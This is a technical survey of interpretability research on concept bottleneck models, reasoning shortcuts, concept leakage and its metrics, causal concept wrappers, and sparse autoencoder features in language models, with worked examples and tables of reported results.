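In their example, the training data for the parity task contain every kind of pair except an even digit followed by an odd one. A model can learn each digit's parity, 0 for even and 1 for odd, and subtract the second from the first. This correctly gives 0 for two even or two odd digits and 1 for an odd digit followed by an even one, but it wrongly gives −1 for an even digit followed by an odd one. The model has learned neither the intended concepts nor the intended rule, but the error doesn't show up in training.

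To say what the model should have learned, let g be the true concepts, c the learned ones, β* the correct rule and β the learned rule. A model has the *intended semantics* if there are a permutation matrix P and an invertible function ψᵢ for each learned concept such that

c = ψ(Pg) and β(c) = β*(P⁻¹ψ⁻¹(c)).

The first equation means that the learned concepts match the true ones except for their order and a reversible recoding of each. The second means that the learned rule undoes these changes and then applies the correct rule. For example, a model could use the code "8" for the digit 3 and "3" for the digit 8, as long as its rule swapped them back. It would then give the right answer for every pair, including pairs absent from its training data.

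This definition also explains when optimal matching can recover the concepts' names. Suppose we tabulate how often each true digit occurs with each learned code. If the model has the intended semantics, every row and every column has exactly one non-empty cell. Optimal matching selects those cells because they give the highest total, so every code gets its correct name. But if the model reduces ten digits to two codes, five digits share each code, and any name we choose is wrong for four of them.

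Bortolotti and colleagues prove that a model must have the intended semantics under the following conditions:

- The input determines the true concepts without ambiguity.
- The true concepts determine the correct label.
- No deterministic joint shortcut exists. That is, every fixed combination of a concept map and a rule that fits the training distribution has the intended semantics.
- The learned rule never gains from hedging. If two sets of concepts lead to different labels, dividing the probability between them must not make the model more confident than the better of the two would alone.
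- The model reaches the maximum likelihood on the training distribution.

The third condition is the hardest to meet. In a parity task with only four possible digits and a shared network, Bortolotti and colleagues count 63 shortcuts when the rule is fixed. A hand calculation gives the same number, since 32 maps preserve the parity of the sum, swapping the order of the two digits doubles that to 64, and one of the 64 is correct. When the model also learns the rule, they count about 111,000. Most of these differ only in what the rule would do with codes that the model never uses, and ignoring those differences leaves about 127. With eight possible digits, the count is about 5 × 10²⁰, or 4 million if the same differences are ignored.

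The experiments used several models trained on addition, which has no joint shortcuts if the model processes the digits separately, and on parity, which has many. All the models processed the digits separately, and none had concept labels. The table gives F1 scores averaged over five seeds. "Rule" is the learned rule's score when it receives the true digits, matched to the model's codes.

| Model | Addition: labels | Digits | Rule | Parity: labels | Digits | Rule |
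|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog (has the correct rule) | 0.98 | 0.99 | – | 0.99 | 0.43 | – |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| Self-explaining network | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

On parity, the models predicted the labels well but learned poor concepts, and their rules did little better than chance (about 0.5). The scores for Deep Symbolic Learning are almost exactly those expected from a model that reduces every digit to its parity. After the best possible matching, such a model correctly identifies two of the ten digits. Those two each have an F1 of 0.33 and the other eight have 0, for an average of 0.07. The self-explaining network, which also has to reconstruct the images, kept the digits almost completely separate but still assigned many of them wrongly.

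The good results on addition fit the theorem, but they also depended on a small term in the concept bottleneck's loss that encourages it to use all its codes. Without this term, the model still scored 0.98 on the labels, but its score on the digits fell from 0.99 to 0.74 and the score for its rule fell to 0.37. The theorem applies only to models at the exact optimum, so it doesn't guarantee that a model close to the optimum has learned the right concepts.

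Bortolotti and colleagues also trained the concept bottleneck on the parity data that lacks one kind of pair. It scored 0.99 on the kinds of pair it had seen and 0.01 on the missing kind. Adding labels for all the digits raised the score on the missing kind only to 0.40, because the learned rule could still be wrong. When they also trained the rule directly on true digits and the correct answers, that score reached 0.97.

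On parity, three less demanding remedies did not improve the digit scores, even in combination. They were reconstruction, encouraging the model to use all codes, and contrastive learning, which trains a model to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same image. Contrastive learning made the model merge digits less, but its digit scores still did not improve. This is unsurprising, since a model can distinguish all ten digits and still mislabel them.

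### GlanceNets

GlanceNets, which Marconato, Passerini and Teso introduced in 2022, combine a variational autoencoder with a concept bottleneck. The encoder divides its variables into two sets. One set, z_J, contains the concepts that a person should be able to interpret, and a linear classifier uses only these to predict the label y. The other set holds whatever else the decoder needs to rebuild the image. Training maximises

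E[log p(x|z) + log p(y|z_J)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|y)).

Unlike in the ordinary variational autoencoder, the second term rewards correct labels, and the reference distribution p(z|y) has a separate normal distribution for each class instead of a single one for all images. For images with concept labels, training also penalises any difference between the concept variables and those labels. This penalty ties each variable to a particular concept, which avoids the ambiguity of the rotation.

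The aim is alignment, meaning that the model's variables match a person's concepts simply enough for the person's names for the concepts to apply to the variables too. Marconato and colleagues require each interpretable variable to depend monotonically on one concept, so that a variable for size always rises or always falls as the object gets larger. They explicitly don't require completeness, so two variables could both depend on size, perhaps on different scales.

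GlanceNets had better alignment than ordinary concept bottlenecks in 13 of 15 comparisons, and similar accuracy on the task in 14. The comparisons used dSprites, MPI3D and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and varied the share of training images with concept labels from 1 to 100 per cent. The lead in alignment was as much as 15 percentage points on dSprites, at least 8 on MPI3D, and almost 8 on CelebA with all the labels.

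On dSprites and MPI3D, both types of model were already very well aligned when 1 per cent of the images had labels. For dSprites, that is still nearly 6,000 labelled images, and both datasets contain practically every combination of their concepts. On CelebA, where the labelled concepts describe only part of each photograph, both types did badly with 1 per cent of the images labelled and improved as the number of labels grew.

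The alignment results are limited evidence about completeness. The score is a linear variant of the Eastwood and Williams scores, but the published formula doesn't exactly match either completeness or disentanglement. It calculates shares by dividing each weight by its concept's total, as completeness does, and then adds up the entropy terms for each variable, as disentanglement does. The experiments also used as many variables as concepts, with one variable for each value of a categorical concept. A well-disentangled model therefore had few spare variables to split a concept across, so the results don't show how often GlanceNets would split concepts if they had more.

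GlanceNets can also reject unfamiliar images. During training, the model records the centre of each class's codes. It then rejects an image if its code is too far from every centre or its reconstruction is too poor, with thresholds set to accept about 95 per cent of the training images. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a model trained only on the digits 4 and 5, which rejects a 3 because its code is far from both centres and an 8 because the decoder can't rebuild it. In their experiment, such a model rejected about 85 per cent of images of other digits. Rejection is meant to limit concept leakage, where a variable carries information beyond the concept it is named for. It stops the classifier from using the variables on images where their names may not be valid, but it doesn't improve the variables themselves.

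### Concept labels from vision-language models

GlanceNets still need people to label some images. Since 2022, researchers have tried to avoid that work by taking the labels from vision-language models, which learn from images together with text. Someone writes a list of concepts, such as "grey hair" or "hooked beak", the vision-language model predicts whether each is present in each image, and a concept bottleneck learns from those predictions.

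Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, tested how good the resulting concepts are. They compared three published designs (LaBo, LF-CBM and VLG-CBM) with a standard concept bottleneck that learned from human labels. They also built a simple model of their own that learned from LLaVA's answers to a yes-or-no question about each concept. For each dataset, all the models had the same list of concepts: 42 for Shapes3D (computer-drawn scenes), 39 for CelebA and 112 for CUB (bird photographs).

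The quality of the machine labels varied widely between datasets. On CUB, the model Grounding DINO had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.90 against the human labels. On CelebA, no vision-language model exceeded 0.69 on either measure. On Shapes3D, which has only simple properties such as colour and shape, the precision was at most 0.32. Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial scenes differ too much from the photographs the models were trained on.

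The next table gives the disentanglement of each concept bottleneck, with the effective number of concepts per variable in brackets.

| Model | Source of concept labels | Shapes3D | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | People | 0.99 (1.0) | 0.74 (2.6) | 0.75 (3.3) |
| Simple model | LLaVA | 0.20 (20) | 0.39 (9) | 0.27 (31) |
| LaBo | CLIP | 0.28 (15) | 0.28 (14) | 0.18 (48) |
| LF-CBM | CLIP | 0.28 (15) | 0.29 (13) | 0.19 (46) |
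| VLG-CBM | Grounding DINO | 0.24 (17) | 0.21 (18) | 0.60 (6.6) |

A variable that LF-CBM labels "hooked beak" is therefore typically informative about dozens of other properties of the bird. Some of this comes from real correlations, since birds of the same species share many features. Even the model with human labels effectively had 3.3 concepts per variable on CUB. But LF-CBM had about 14 times as many on the same photographs, which correlations can't explain.

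These problems were hard to detect from the models' task performance. On CUB, where the task is to identify the species, LF-CBM had an F1 of 0.68, compared with 0.69 for the model with human labels. On Shapes3D, where the task is to detect a red pill-shaped object, it scored 0.96, compared with 0.99. On CelebA, all three published designs predicted the celebrity's labelled gender slightly better than the model with human labels.

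The paper also reports how well each variable detects its own concept, using the area under the ROC curve. This is normally the probability that the model ranks an image with the concept above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Most of the models with machine labels scored between 0.17 and 0.43, which would mean they tended to rank images without the concept higher. The researchers may have rescaled the measure, so these figures are more reliable for comparing the models than for judging any one of them.

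The study doesn't report completeness. Low disentanglement rules out a one-to-one mapping, but it doesn't by itself prove that the models split their concepts. On CUB, VLG-CBM had by far the most accurate machine labels and also came closest to the model trained on human labels, which suggests that much of the problem lies in the labels. Debole and colleagues thought larger vision-language models might label images better but left them out because of the cost of running them.

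## Human meaning, concept leakage and causal use

Even when each variable is paired with one concept, the concept's name may be an unreliable label for the variable. The variable's values may depend on the concept in a way that people can't interpret, the variable may also carry information about something else, and the model may not use the variable to compute its output.

### The name transfer game

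Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, argue that whether a concept is interpretable depends on the person interpreting it. A doctor may need the word "intraepithelial" in an explanation, but a patient may not understand it. Marconato et al. therefore treat the person as a second observer, who sees the same images as the model and describes them in familiar concepts. These concepts need not be the factors that produced the images. For example, an apple looks ripe because of biological processes that few people understand, but almost everyone understands the concept "red".

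To decide when a name can pass from a person's concept to a model's variable, they imagine someone with a set of knobs, one for each concept, and a display of the model's variables. The person turns the knob for size, sees which variable moves, and calls that variable "size". For this to work, each variable must respond to only one knob, which is disentanglement. It must also respond simply, always rising or always falling, on average, as the knob goes up. In symbols,

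vⱼ = μⱼ(z_π(j), nⱼ),

where π(j) is the one concept that variable j depends on, nⱼ is random noise, and μⱼ is monotonic after averaging over the noise. These are nearly the same conditions for alignment as in GlanceNets, but they apply to a particular person's concepts and not to the factors behind the data.

A variable can meet the first condition and fail the second. Suppose v1 encodes the size of an object like this:

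| Size in cm | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

Here v1 depends only on size, and every size has its own code. A random forest can decode size from v1 perfectly, so if no other variable encodes size, the completeness score for size is 1. But when v1 rises from 3 to 4, the size drops from 6 cm to 1 cm, and when v1 rises to 5, the size jumps to 5 cm. A person could memorise six codes but could not memorise an arbitrary shuffling of a continuous range.

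A linear probe detects the scrambling, since the correlation between size and v1 is only 0.09. Marconato and colleagues note that a perfect score with linear probes therefore implies both conditions, but they recommend measuring disentanglement and simplicity separately because linear probes also penalise curved relationships that are harmless.

Alignment also reduces the number of examples a person has to label. If a model encodes 20 yes-or-no concepts in an arbitrary reversible way, working out the code could take up to 2²⁰ labelled examples, or about a million. If the model is aligned, the number of examples grows only in proportion to the number of concepts, because changing each concept once reveals which variable encodes it.

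Marconato and colleagues don't claim that alignment guarantees understanding, since people can still be inattentive or overwhelmed by too many concepts. Alignment also doesn't have to be perfect for every concept. Someone using a model to sort apples needs "red" to have its usual meaning, but it doesn't matter what the model does with "blue".

### Disentanglement under intervention

In collected data, a variable that encodes only shape will also predict colour if most of the circles happen to be yellow. Turning a knob avoids this problem because it changes one concept and leaves the others alone. Marconato and colleagues therefore define disentanglement by intervention, using a measure called PIDA that Suter and others introduced in 2019:

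PIDA = d( p(vⱼ | do(zᵢ = a)), p(vⱼ | do(zᵢ = a, z₋ᵢ = b)) ).

The notation do(zᵢ = a) means an experimenter sets concept i to the value a. In the second distribution, the experimenter also sets all the other concepts, z₋ᵢ, to the values b. The function d measures the difference between the two distributions of variable j. We take the largest difference over all choices of b, then average over a. The variable is disentangled if the result is 0 for at least one concept, because changing the other concepts does not affect the variable once that concept is fixed.

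Suppose that v = shape + 0.5 × colour, where each concept is −1 or +1 with equal probability. With one concept set to +1, let d be the amount the average of v changes when we set the other to +1 as well. If we set shape first, the average rises from 1 to 1.5, so d is 0.5 for shape. If we set colour first, the average rises from 0.5 to 1.5, so d is 1 for colour. Neither value is 0, so v is entangled, but it is closer to being a variable for shape because d is smaller for shape.

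The definition is hard to apply to real-world data. A program can redraw a circle in another colour, but nobody can change one property of a bird in a photograph and be sure that nothing else has changed.

### Alignment in blocks

Some concepts are easier to match as a group. A person may think of an object's position in terms of horizontal and vertical coordinates, while a model stores its distance and direction from the centre. Neither of the model's variables matches either of the person's concepts, but the two variables together match the pair. Marconato and colleagues account for such cases by dividing the person's concepts and the model's variables into blocks. Each block of variables must depend on only one block of concepts, and the mapping within a block must be reversible and simple enough for the person to anticipate.

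The second requirement excludes groups that make no sense to people. A block that mixed nose shape with sky colour could be perfectly reversible, but a change in someone's nose might then alter the numbers that represent the sky. Only user studies can settle whether a mapping is simple enough, because the answer depends on the user.

Blocks also help when one concept affects another. For example, heating a piece of metal changes its colour. Suppose v1 is the metal's temperature in Celsius, v2 its colour and v3 its temperature in Fahrenheit. Heating the metal changes all three variables, but v2 is still disentangled because it changes only when the colour does. If someone fixes the colour directly, heating the metal no longer changes v2. Representing temperature in both v1 and v3 lowers completeness, but alignment doesn't require completeness.

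So far, the person has changed only the metal and watched the model. Editing the model is harder. If the person raises v1 and v3 inside the network, they would expect v2 to change too, because colour changes with temperature. But the network may not connect those variables, and it would then represent hot metal with the colour of cold metal. To rule this out, the causal links among the model's variables must also match those among the person's concepts, a property known as causal abstraction. Marconato and colleagues acknowledge that no existing score suits concepts that depend on one another.

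### Concept leakage

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) gave an early and extreme demonstration of concept leakage, in which a variable carries information beyond the concept it is named for. They trained a network to output the probabilities that a handwritten digit was a four and that it was a five, but removed every four and five from the images, so both concepts were always absent. They then froze this network and trained a second one to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two probabilities. Because the true concepts never varied, the second network should have been right half the time, but it was right for 69 per cent of the test images.

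The first network was trained without the odd-or-even labels, so its training did not reward encoding them. The information came from the probabilities, which depend on how far an image lies from the boundary between "four" and "not four". Some digits that are not fours look more like a four than others do. The probability of a four had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the images varied, and that direction alone predicted odd or even with 86 per cent accuracy.

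Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another experiment, the label was whether at least two of three independent numbers, x, y and z, were positive, but the bottleneck had variables only for the signs of x and y. With the true signs of x and y, the best possible area under the ROC curve (AUC) is 0.875, because z decides the label whenever x and y disagree. Mahinpei and colleagues trained the bottleneck on the concepts and the label together, and it reached an AUC of 0.999. Each of its two variables also predicted the sign of z, with an AUC of about 0.75. Adding a spare variable did not prevent the leakage, and that variable did not consistently represent the missing concept.

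Marconato and colleagues define leakage as an improvement in prediction:

Λ = (best average log-likelihood of the label using the variables) − (best average log-likelihood without them).

They measure it on data where the label depends only on factors that the variables should not encode. In their example, a model learns the shape and size of a white object on a black background, and the label is whether the object is nearer the top right corner or the bottom left. The argument that leakage is a failure of disentanglement then takes three steps:

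1. If each variable depends only on the concept it is named for, moving the object does not change the variables for shape and size.
2. The experimenter sets the position independently of shape and size, so these variables contain no information about position.
3. The label depends only on position, so the variables cannot improve its prediction, and Λ = 0.

Any leakage therefore means that some variable depends on more than its own concept. But a variable might also contain extra information without leakage, if this label does not use that information. In the digits experiment, 69 per cent accuracy on two equally common labels implies that the probabilities carried at least 0.11 bits of information, out of a possible 1 bit, about whether the digit was odd or even.

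The second step fails if the concepts are correlated. If large objects tended to be near the top right corner, even a perfect size variable would help to predict the label. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) allows for this by counting as leakage only the accuracy beyond what the best possible predictor could achieve with the true concepts.

Researchers disagree about whether yes-or-no values stop leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) states that no leakage is possible if a model learns its concepts separately from the task and rounds them to 0 or 1. Rounding would remove most of the information in the digits experiment, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts captured more about the images than they expected. A rounded variable can also leak through its mistakes. If a detector for fours wrongly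 responds to some nines, then in data without fours, a positive answer reveals that the digit is odd.

### Why concept accuracy misses leakage, and how impurity scores detect it

Concept accuracy depends only on which side of a threshold a value falls. Probabilities of 0.01 and 0.04 both count as a correct "no", even if the difference between them carries other information.

In *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023) built a code with five yes-or-no concepts and one variable for each. A variable is between 0 and 0.05 if its concept is absent and between 0.95 and 1 if it is present. They divided each range into 16 slices, one for every combination of the other four concepts, and chose the value from the matching slice. Each variable therefore predicts its own concept with perfect accuracy but also reveals the other four.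 In a pure version of the code, they chose each value at random from the whole range for an absent or present concept.

Their oracle impurity score compares what each variable can predict with what its true concept can predict. They first train a small neural network for every pair of variable i and concept j, and record the AUC as entry πᵢⱼ of a "purity matrix". They then make a second matrix, π*, using the true concepts in place of the variables. With k concepts, the score is

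OIS = (2/k) √( Σᵢⱼ (πᵢⱼ − π*ᵢⱼ)² ).

For example, if colour and shape are independent, each true concept predicts itself with an AUC of 1 and the other with an AUC of 0.5. If the learned colour variable also predicts shape with an AUC of 0.75, and everything else is ideal, the score is 0.25. Since π* includes any real correlation between concepts, a model isn't penalised for reproducing it.

The niche impurity score detects information spread over several variables. For each concept, it excludes variables whose correlation with the concept exceeds a threshold and measures how well a classifier can predict the concept from the others. The score is the average AUC over all concepts and over thresholds from 0 to 1. Lower is better, and 0.5 means the remaining variables provide no information about the concepts.

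| Score | Pure code | Impure code |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle impurity (lower is better) | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Niche impurity (lower is better) | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Disentanglement (D) | 1.00 | 0.995 |
| MIG | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SAP | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Disentanglement hardly changes because the probe for each concept can use that concept's own variable and ignore the slices in the other variables. Completeness, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues did not test, should stay close to 1 for the same reason. The MIG result comes from the way they estimated mutual information. In the impure code, every variable fully determines every concept, so an exact calculation of MIG would give 0. But bins of width 0.05, for instance, would put all 16 slices into one bin, hiding the differences between them.

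The oracle impurity score also misses most of the leakage here. The concepts in this test were slightly correlated, so one true concept predicts another with an AUC of 0.58. A perfect probe on the impure code would raise all 20 such values to 1, giving a score of 0.75. The measured score was 0.23, less than a third of that, presumably because the small networks could not resolve slices only 0.003 wide. A low impurity score is therefore weaker evidence than a high one.

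In trained models, impurity was associated with practical problems. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained two concept bottlenecks on images of simple shapes. For one of them, the background colour matched the class in 75 per cent of the training images. Both models recognised the concepts in clean test images with similarly high accuracy, but the one trained with coloured backgrounds performed poorly on the task and had higher impurity on both scores. Its variables had probably encoded the background along with the concepts.

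In another test, they replaced randomly chosen concept values with the correct ones. This raised the task accuracy of a bottleneck that used probabilities but sharply lowered the accuracy of one that used unbounded scores. The bottleneck with unbounded scores had been slightly more accurate before the corrections, and it was more impure. When a variable for one concept also carries information about another, correcting the variable can erase that information or make it false.

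Concept labels did not guarantee purity. Standard concept bottlenecks were the purest models in the comparison, but concept whitening, which also uses labels, was at least as impure by the oracle score as some methods that use no labels.

### Whether some leakage is acceptable

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that removing all leakage makes models impractical, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. On bird photographs with only 22 labelled concepts, a bottleneck trained to prevent leakage identified the species in 47.6 per cent of images. A hybrid model with 500 additional, unlabelled variables reached 73.3 per cent and predicted the 22 concepts about as well. The hybrid also responded well to corrections, because its training penalised wrong answers when all the labelled concepts were set to their true values.

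For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five variables with the largest weights in the two models. On average, the models shared 4.3 of the five, about as many as two leak-free models trained from different random seeds (4.5). But the other variables could still have a large combined effect, and the hybrid model's advantage of 26 percentage points must come largely from information that the 22 concepts don't contain. The extra variables leave the explanation incomplete but don't make its named parts wrong. Because they have no names, they mislead a reader less than a variable called "four" that reveals whether a number is odd or even.

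The proposal calls leakage benign if the representation keeps all the information about the label that the named concepts lack, and if the information about each named concept stays in the part that a correction changes. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that these conditions don't guarantee useful corrections, since the layer that predicts the label matters too. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proved that correcting a concept can increase the average error by any amount, even if the second condition holds exactly and the first as closely as one likes.

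Correcting only some of the concepts can make a model's answer worse, which matters because few users will check every concept in a model that has hundreds. Suppose the label is whether a bird's wings and tail are the same colour, and poor lighting makes the model misread both in the same way. Its answer is still right because the two mistakes cancel out. Correcting both keeps the answer right, but correcting only the wings makes it wrong. In Verghese and colleagues' experiments, training for the case where all concepts are correct did not reliably prevent this harm. Adding a penalty whenever one more correction raised the error made it much rarer and smaller.

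### Matching a concept and using it

A variable can match its concept perfectly while the model ignores it, and some leakage scores reward this. Concept–task leakage measures how much more information variable i has about the label y than its true concept zᵢ does. The formula in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(vᵢ; y) − I(zᵢ; y)] / H(y)).

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports average leakage of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck and 0.098 for a model that represents each concept by a vector. This fits the warning in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) that richer representations tend to leak more, though the figures come from a single training run. An energy-based model scored only 0.002 because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts, so its concepts don't explain its predictions.

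In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) tried to train models to use the concepts they report. They give the example of a bird classifier that reports "red plumage" for every cardinal but relies on the crest. Their Causal Concept Wrapper Network (CCW-Net) converts the last internal layer of an existing network into one vector per concept. Each vector's length shows whether the concept is present, and its direction can show how the concept appears in that situation. A new output layer, h, uses only these vectors, and a vector of length zero adds nothing to the output.

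Let M be the full set of vectors, and let Δⱼ be the change in output when concept j is switched on by itself, starting from all zeros. Training adds a penalty for departures from each of three criteria:

- *Necessity:* switching on a concept that is absent should not change the output, h(M).
- *Sufficiency:* the concepts that are present should together produce the correct output, so h(0) + Σ Δⱼ = y, with the sum over present concepts.
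- *Independence:* the separate effects should add up to the total, so h(M) − h(0) = Σ Δⱼ, with the sum over all concepts.

An optional fourth penalty stops the model from relying on only a few of the present concepts. For the necessity criterion, another model generates a realistic vector for the absent concept.

The necessity criterion is unusual because it concerns adding an absent concept, whereas in everyday language a concept is necessary if removing it changes the result. The criterion also partly conflicts with independence. If effects always added up, switching on "dive" in a climbing aircraft would change the output by the full effect of "dive", but the necessity criterion would require that effect to be zero. The network can avoid this contradiction because training enforces independence only on combinations that occur in the data.

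Rountree and colleagues tested the network on three tasks. In the first, an aircraft follows another through a series of manoeuvres. The concepts are climb, dive, lead pursuit (pointing ahead of the other aircraft) and lag pursuit (pointing behind it), and exactly two are present at any time. The second is a driving game with the concepts left, right and straight. The third is identifying 200 bird species from 112 visual attributes. The table gives the percentage of the measured effect on the output that comes from concepts present in the input. The comparison model is CW-Net, an earlier wrapper, for the first two tasks and a standard concept bottleneck for the birds.

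| Task | CCW-Net | CCW-Net without the criteria | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 94.5 | 88.1 | 50.0 |
| Driving | 89.8 | 87.5 | 33.1 |
| Birds | – | 91.3 | 41.6 |

Most of the improvement comes from the network's design, since the three criteria add only 6 percentage points for the aircraft and 2 for driving. The design also increased the error in the driving game, where CCW-Net's average squared error was 28 times CW-Net's, although both could complete the course.

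The difference between matching concepts and using them is clearest in the aircraft results. CCW-Net and CW-Net both had a disentanglement score of almost exactly 1 and a completeness of 0.72, and CW-Net recognised its concepts with 91 and 98 per cent accuracy. Yet only half of CW-Net's effect came from the two concepts that were present, as expected if all four concepts had equal effects. Similarly, when 10 per cent of the concept labels used to train a larger version of CCW-Net were wrong, the share of its effect that came from the concepts present fell from 97 to 72 per cent, while concept accuracy hardly changed and completeness went from 0.75 to 0.77.

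The results from the other two tasks are less clear. In the driving game, CW-Net also had a disentanglement score of only 0.08, against 0.86 for CCW-Net, so the ordinary score would have revealed a problem. In the bird task, the standard bottleneck got about 2.6 of the 112 attributes wrong per image, compared with about 0.4 for CCW-Net. Since only about seven attributes are present in a typical image, some of the effect from "absent" attributes may come from attributes that the model wrongly detected. The underlying image network had also trained on about 80 per cent of the test photographs.

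Rountree and colleagues also cite iVAE, a method for learning disentangled variables. On the aircraft task, it scored 1.00 for disentanglement and 0.89 for completeness, but its share was only 48 per cent. This result is weaker evidence because iVAE's accuracy on the named concepts was close to chance. If its variables don't correspond to the names, the share for "present" concepts means little.

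A high share shows that the effect passes through concepts that are present, but not that each vector contributes only what its name suggests. To measure the effect of "lead pursuit", Rountree and colleagues compare similar situations in which the aircraft climbs or dives, and calculate how far the lead-pursuit vector moves the output between them. The vector may legitimately differ, because pursuit can look different in a climb, but it may also contain information about climbing itself, which would be leakage.

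The method assumes that the list of concepts covers the main factors behind the output. Removing one of the four aircraft concepts lowered the share to between 80 and 95 per cent, depending on the concept. Adding a placebo concept was a harder test. In the smaller aircraft model, the placebo accounted for 98 per cent of the effect without the three criteria and the optional penalty. With them, it still accounted for 28 per cent.

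Measuring the effects also requires enough similar situations that differ in only one concept. When none is close enough, the calculation uses the nearest one available. In CCW-Net, the output layer receives only the concept vectors, so no hidden route from input to output can distort the results. But that layer is new, and it learned to imitate the original network's performance. The measured effects therefore explain the wrapper's decisions, but the original network may not rely on the same concepts.

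## Completeness of sparse autoencoder features in language models

The wrapper networks learn from a list of named concepts, whereas a sparse autoencoder is trained without one to find the concepts that a finished language model already uses. These concepts are hard to identify from individual neurons, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A popular explanation is superposition, the idea that the model represents each concept as a direction in a layer's activations and fits in more concepts than the layer has dimensions by letting the directions overlap slightly. Only a few concepts are active at once, so a method that rebuilds the activations from a few directions at a time might recover the model's original directions.

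An autoencoder does this in two steps,

f = σ(W_enc a + b_enc) and â = W_dec f + b_dec,

where a is the layer's activations, â is their reconstruction, and σ is a function that sets many values to 0. Each entry of f is one latent, the extracted concept. The encoder determines when a latent is active and how strongly. The latent's column of W_dec is the direction that it then adds to the reconstruction. In the simplest version, training minimises

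‖a − â‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ,

where λ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. Nothing in this formula mentions concepts. Designers hope for one latent per concept because that would be an economical way to rebuild the activations, but other arrangements can be cheaper still.

### Compound latents in larger autoencoders

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder might have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square".

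The penalty is lower with nine latents. Suppose "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1. The small autoencoder reconstructs a blue square by activating two latents with a value of 1 each, for a total of 2. The large one activates a single latent that points halfway between the two directions, with a value of √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the nine latents are harder to use, because "blue" is spread across three of them and each represents a shape as much as a colour.

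Combination differs from splitting in the usual sense, where a larger autoencoder divides one latent into narrower ones. Leask and colleagues cite an example from Trenton Bricken and others, in which a larger autoencoder split a latent for base64 text (a way of writing data as letters and digits) into three latents for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text.

Leask and colleagues moved latents from larger autoencoders into smaller ones to find out what the extra latents do. They used eight autoencoders for one layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B. A latent that improved the reconstruction supplied information that the smaller autoencoder lacked, while one that made it worse duplicated something already there. In GPT-2, latents whose directions had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every latent in the smaller autoencoder tended to improve the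 reconstruction, and more similar ones tended to make it worse. Larger autoencoders therefore contain both new concepts and new versions of old ones. Some of the new versions resembled several of the smaller autoencoder's latents, as a latent for "blue square" would resemble those for "blue" and "square".

They then trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first one's latents. This one split a latent for "Einstein" into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", and these parts resembled latents from smaller autoencoders.

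Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. A complete set leaves no concept out, though a single concept may occupy five latents. Their results are evidence against the idea that a large enough autoencoder will find a canonical set, since small ones miss concepts and large ones combine them. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. The experiment doesn't show what the atomic units are, or whether any exist. The second autoencoder also has a sparsity penalty, so it could combine concepts for the same reason as the first.

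### Absorption

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a less obvious failure, in which the latent for a specific concept can take over part of a general concept that it implies. For example, the word "short" should activate both a latent for "short" and a latent for "starts with S". But the autoencoder can activate fewer latents by adding the "starts with S" direction to the "short" latent and leaving the general latent off.

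They reproduced this with four artificial features, represented by mutually perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space, and an autoencoder with four latents. When the features occurred independently, each got its own latent. They then made one feature, present in 5 per cent of inputs, occur only with another, present in 25 per cent. The common feature's latent stopped responding whenever the rarer feature was present, and the rarer feature's latent pointed in the combined direction of the two. The other two features kept their own latents.

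The common feature's latent now has no false positives, but it misses a fifth of the feature's occurrences. A decision tree predicting the common feature would split first on that latent and then on the absorbing latent, with Gini importances of 0.75 and 0.25. This gives the feature a completeness of 0.59, or about 1.8 effective latents. The absorbing latent's disentanglement also falls, to 0.64, because it now helps to predict two features. If the specific feature were much rarer, both scores would stay close to 1, although the common feature's latent would still fail to activate every time the specific feature occurred.

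Chanin and colleagues studied how sparse autoencoders represent the first letters of words in Gemma-2-2B. In one public autoencoder, the main latent for words starting with S detects them fairly well, with an F1 of 0.81, but does not activate on "short". A latent for variants of "short" activates instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a supervised probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's similarity. But it activates about five times as strongly on "short" as the main latent does on other S words, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

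The language model relies on that contribution. When the researchers prompted the model for the first letter of "short", setting the "short" latent to zero reduced its preference for the correct letter far more than removing any other latent did. After they took the "starts with S" component out of the latent's direction, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect.

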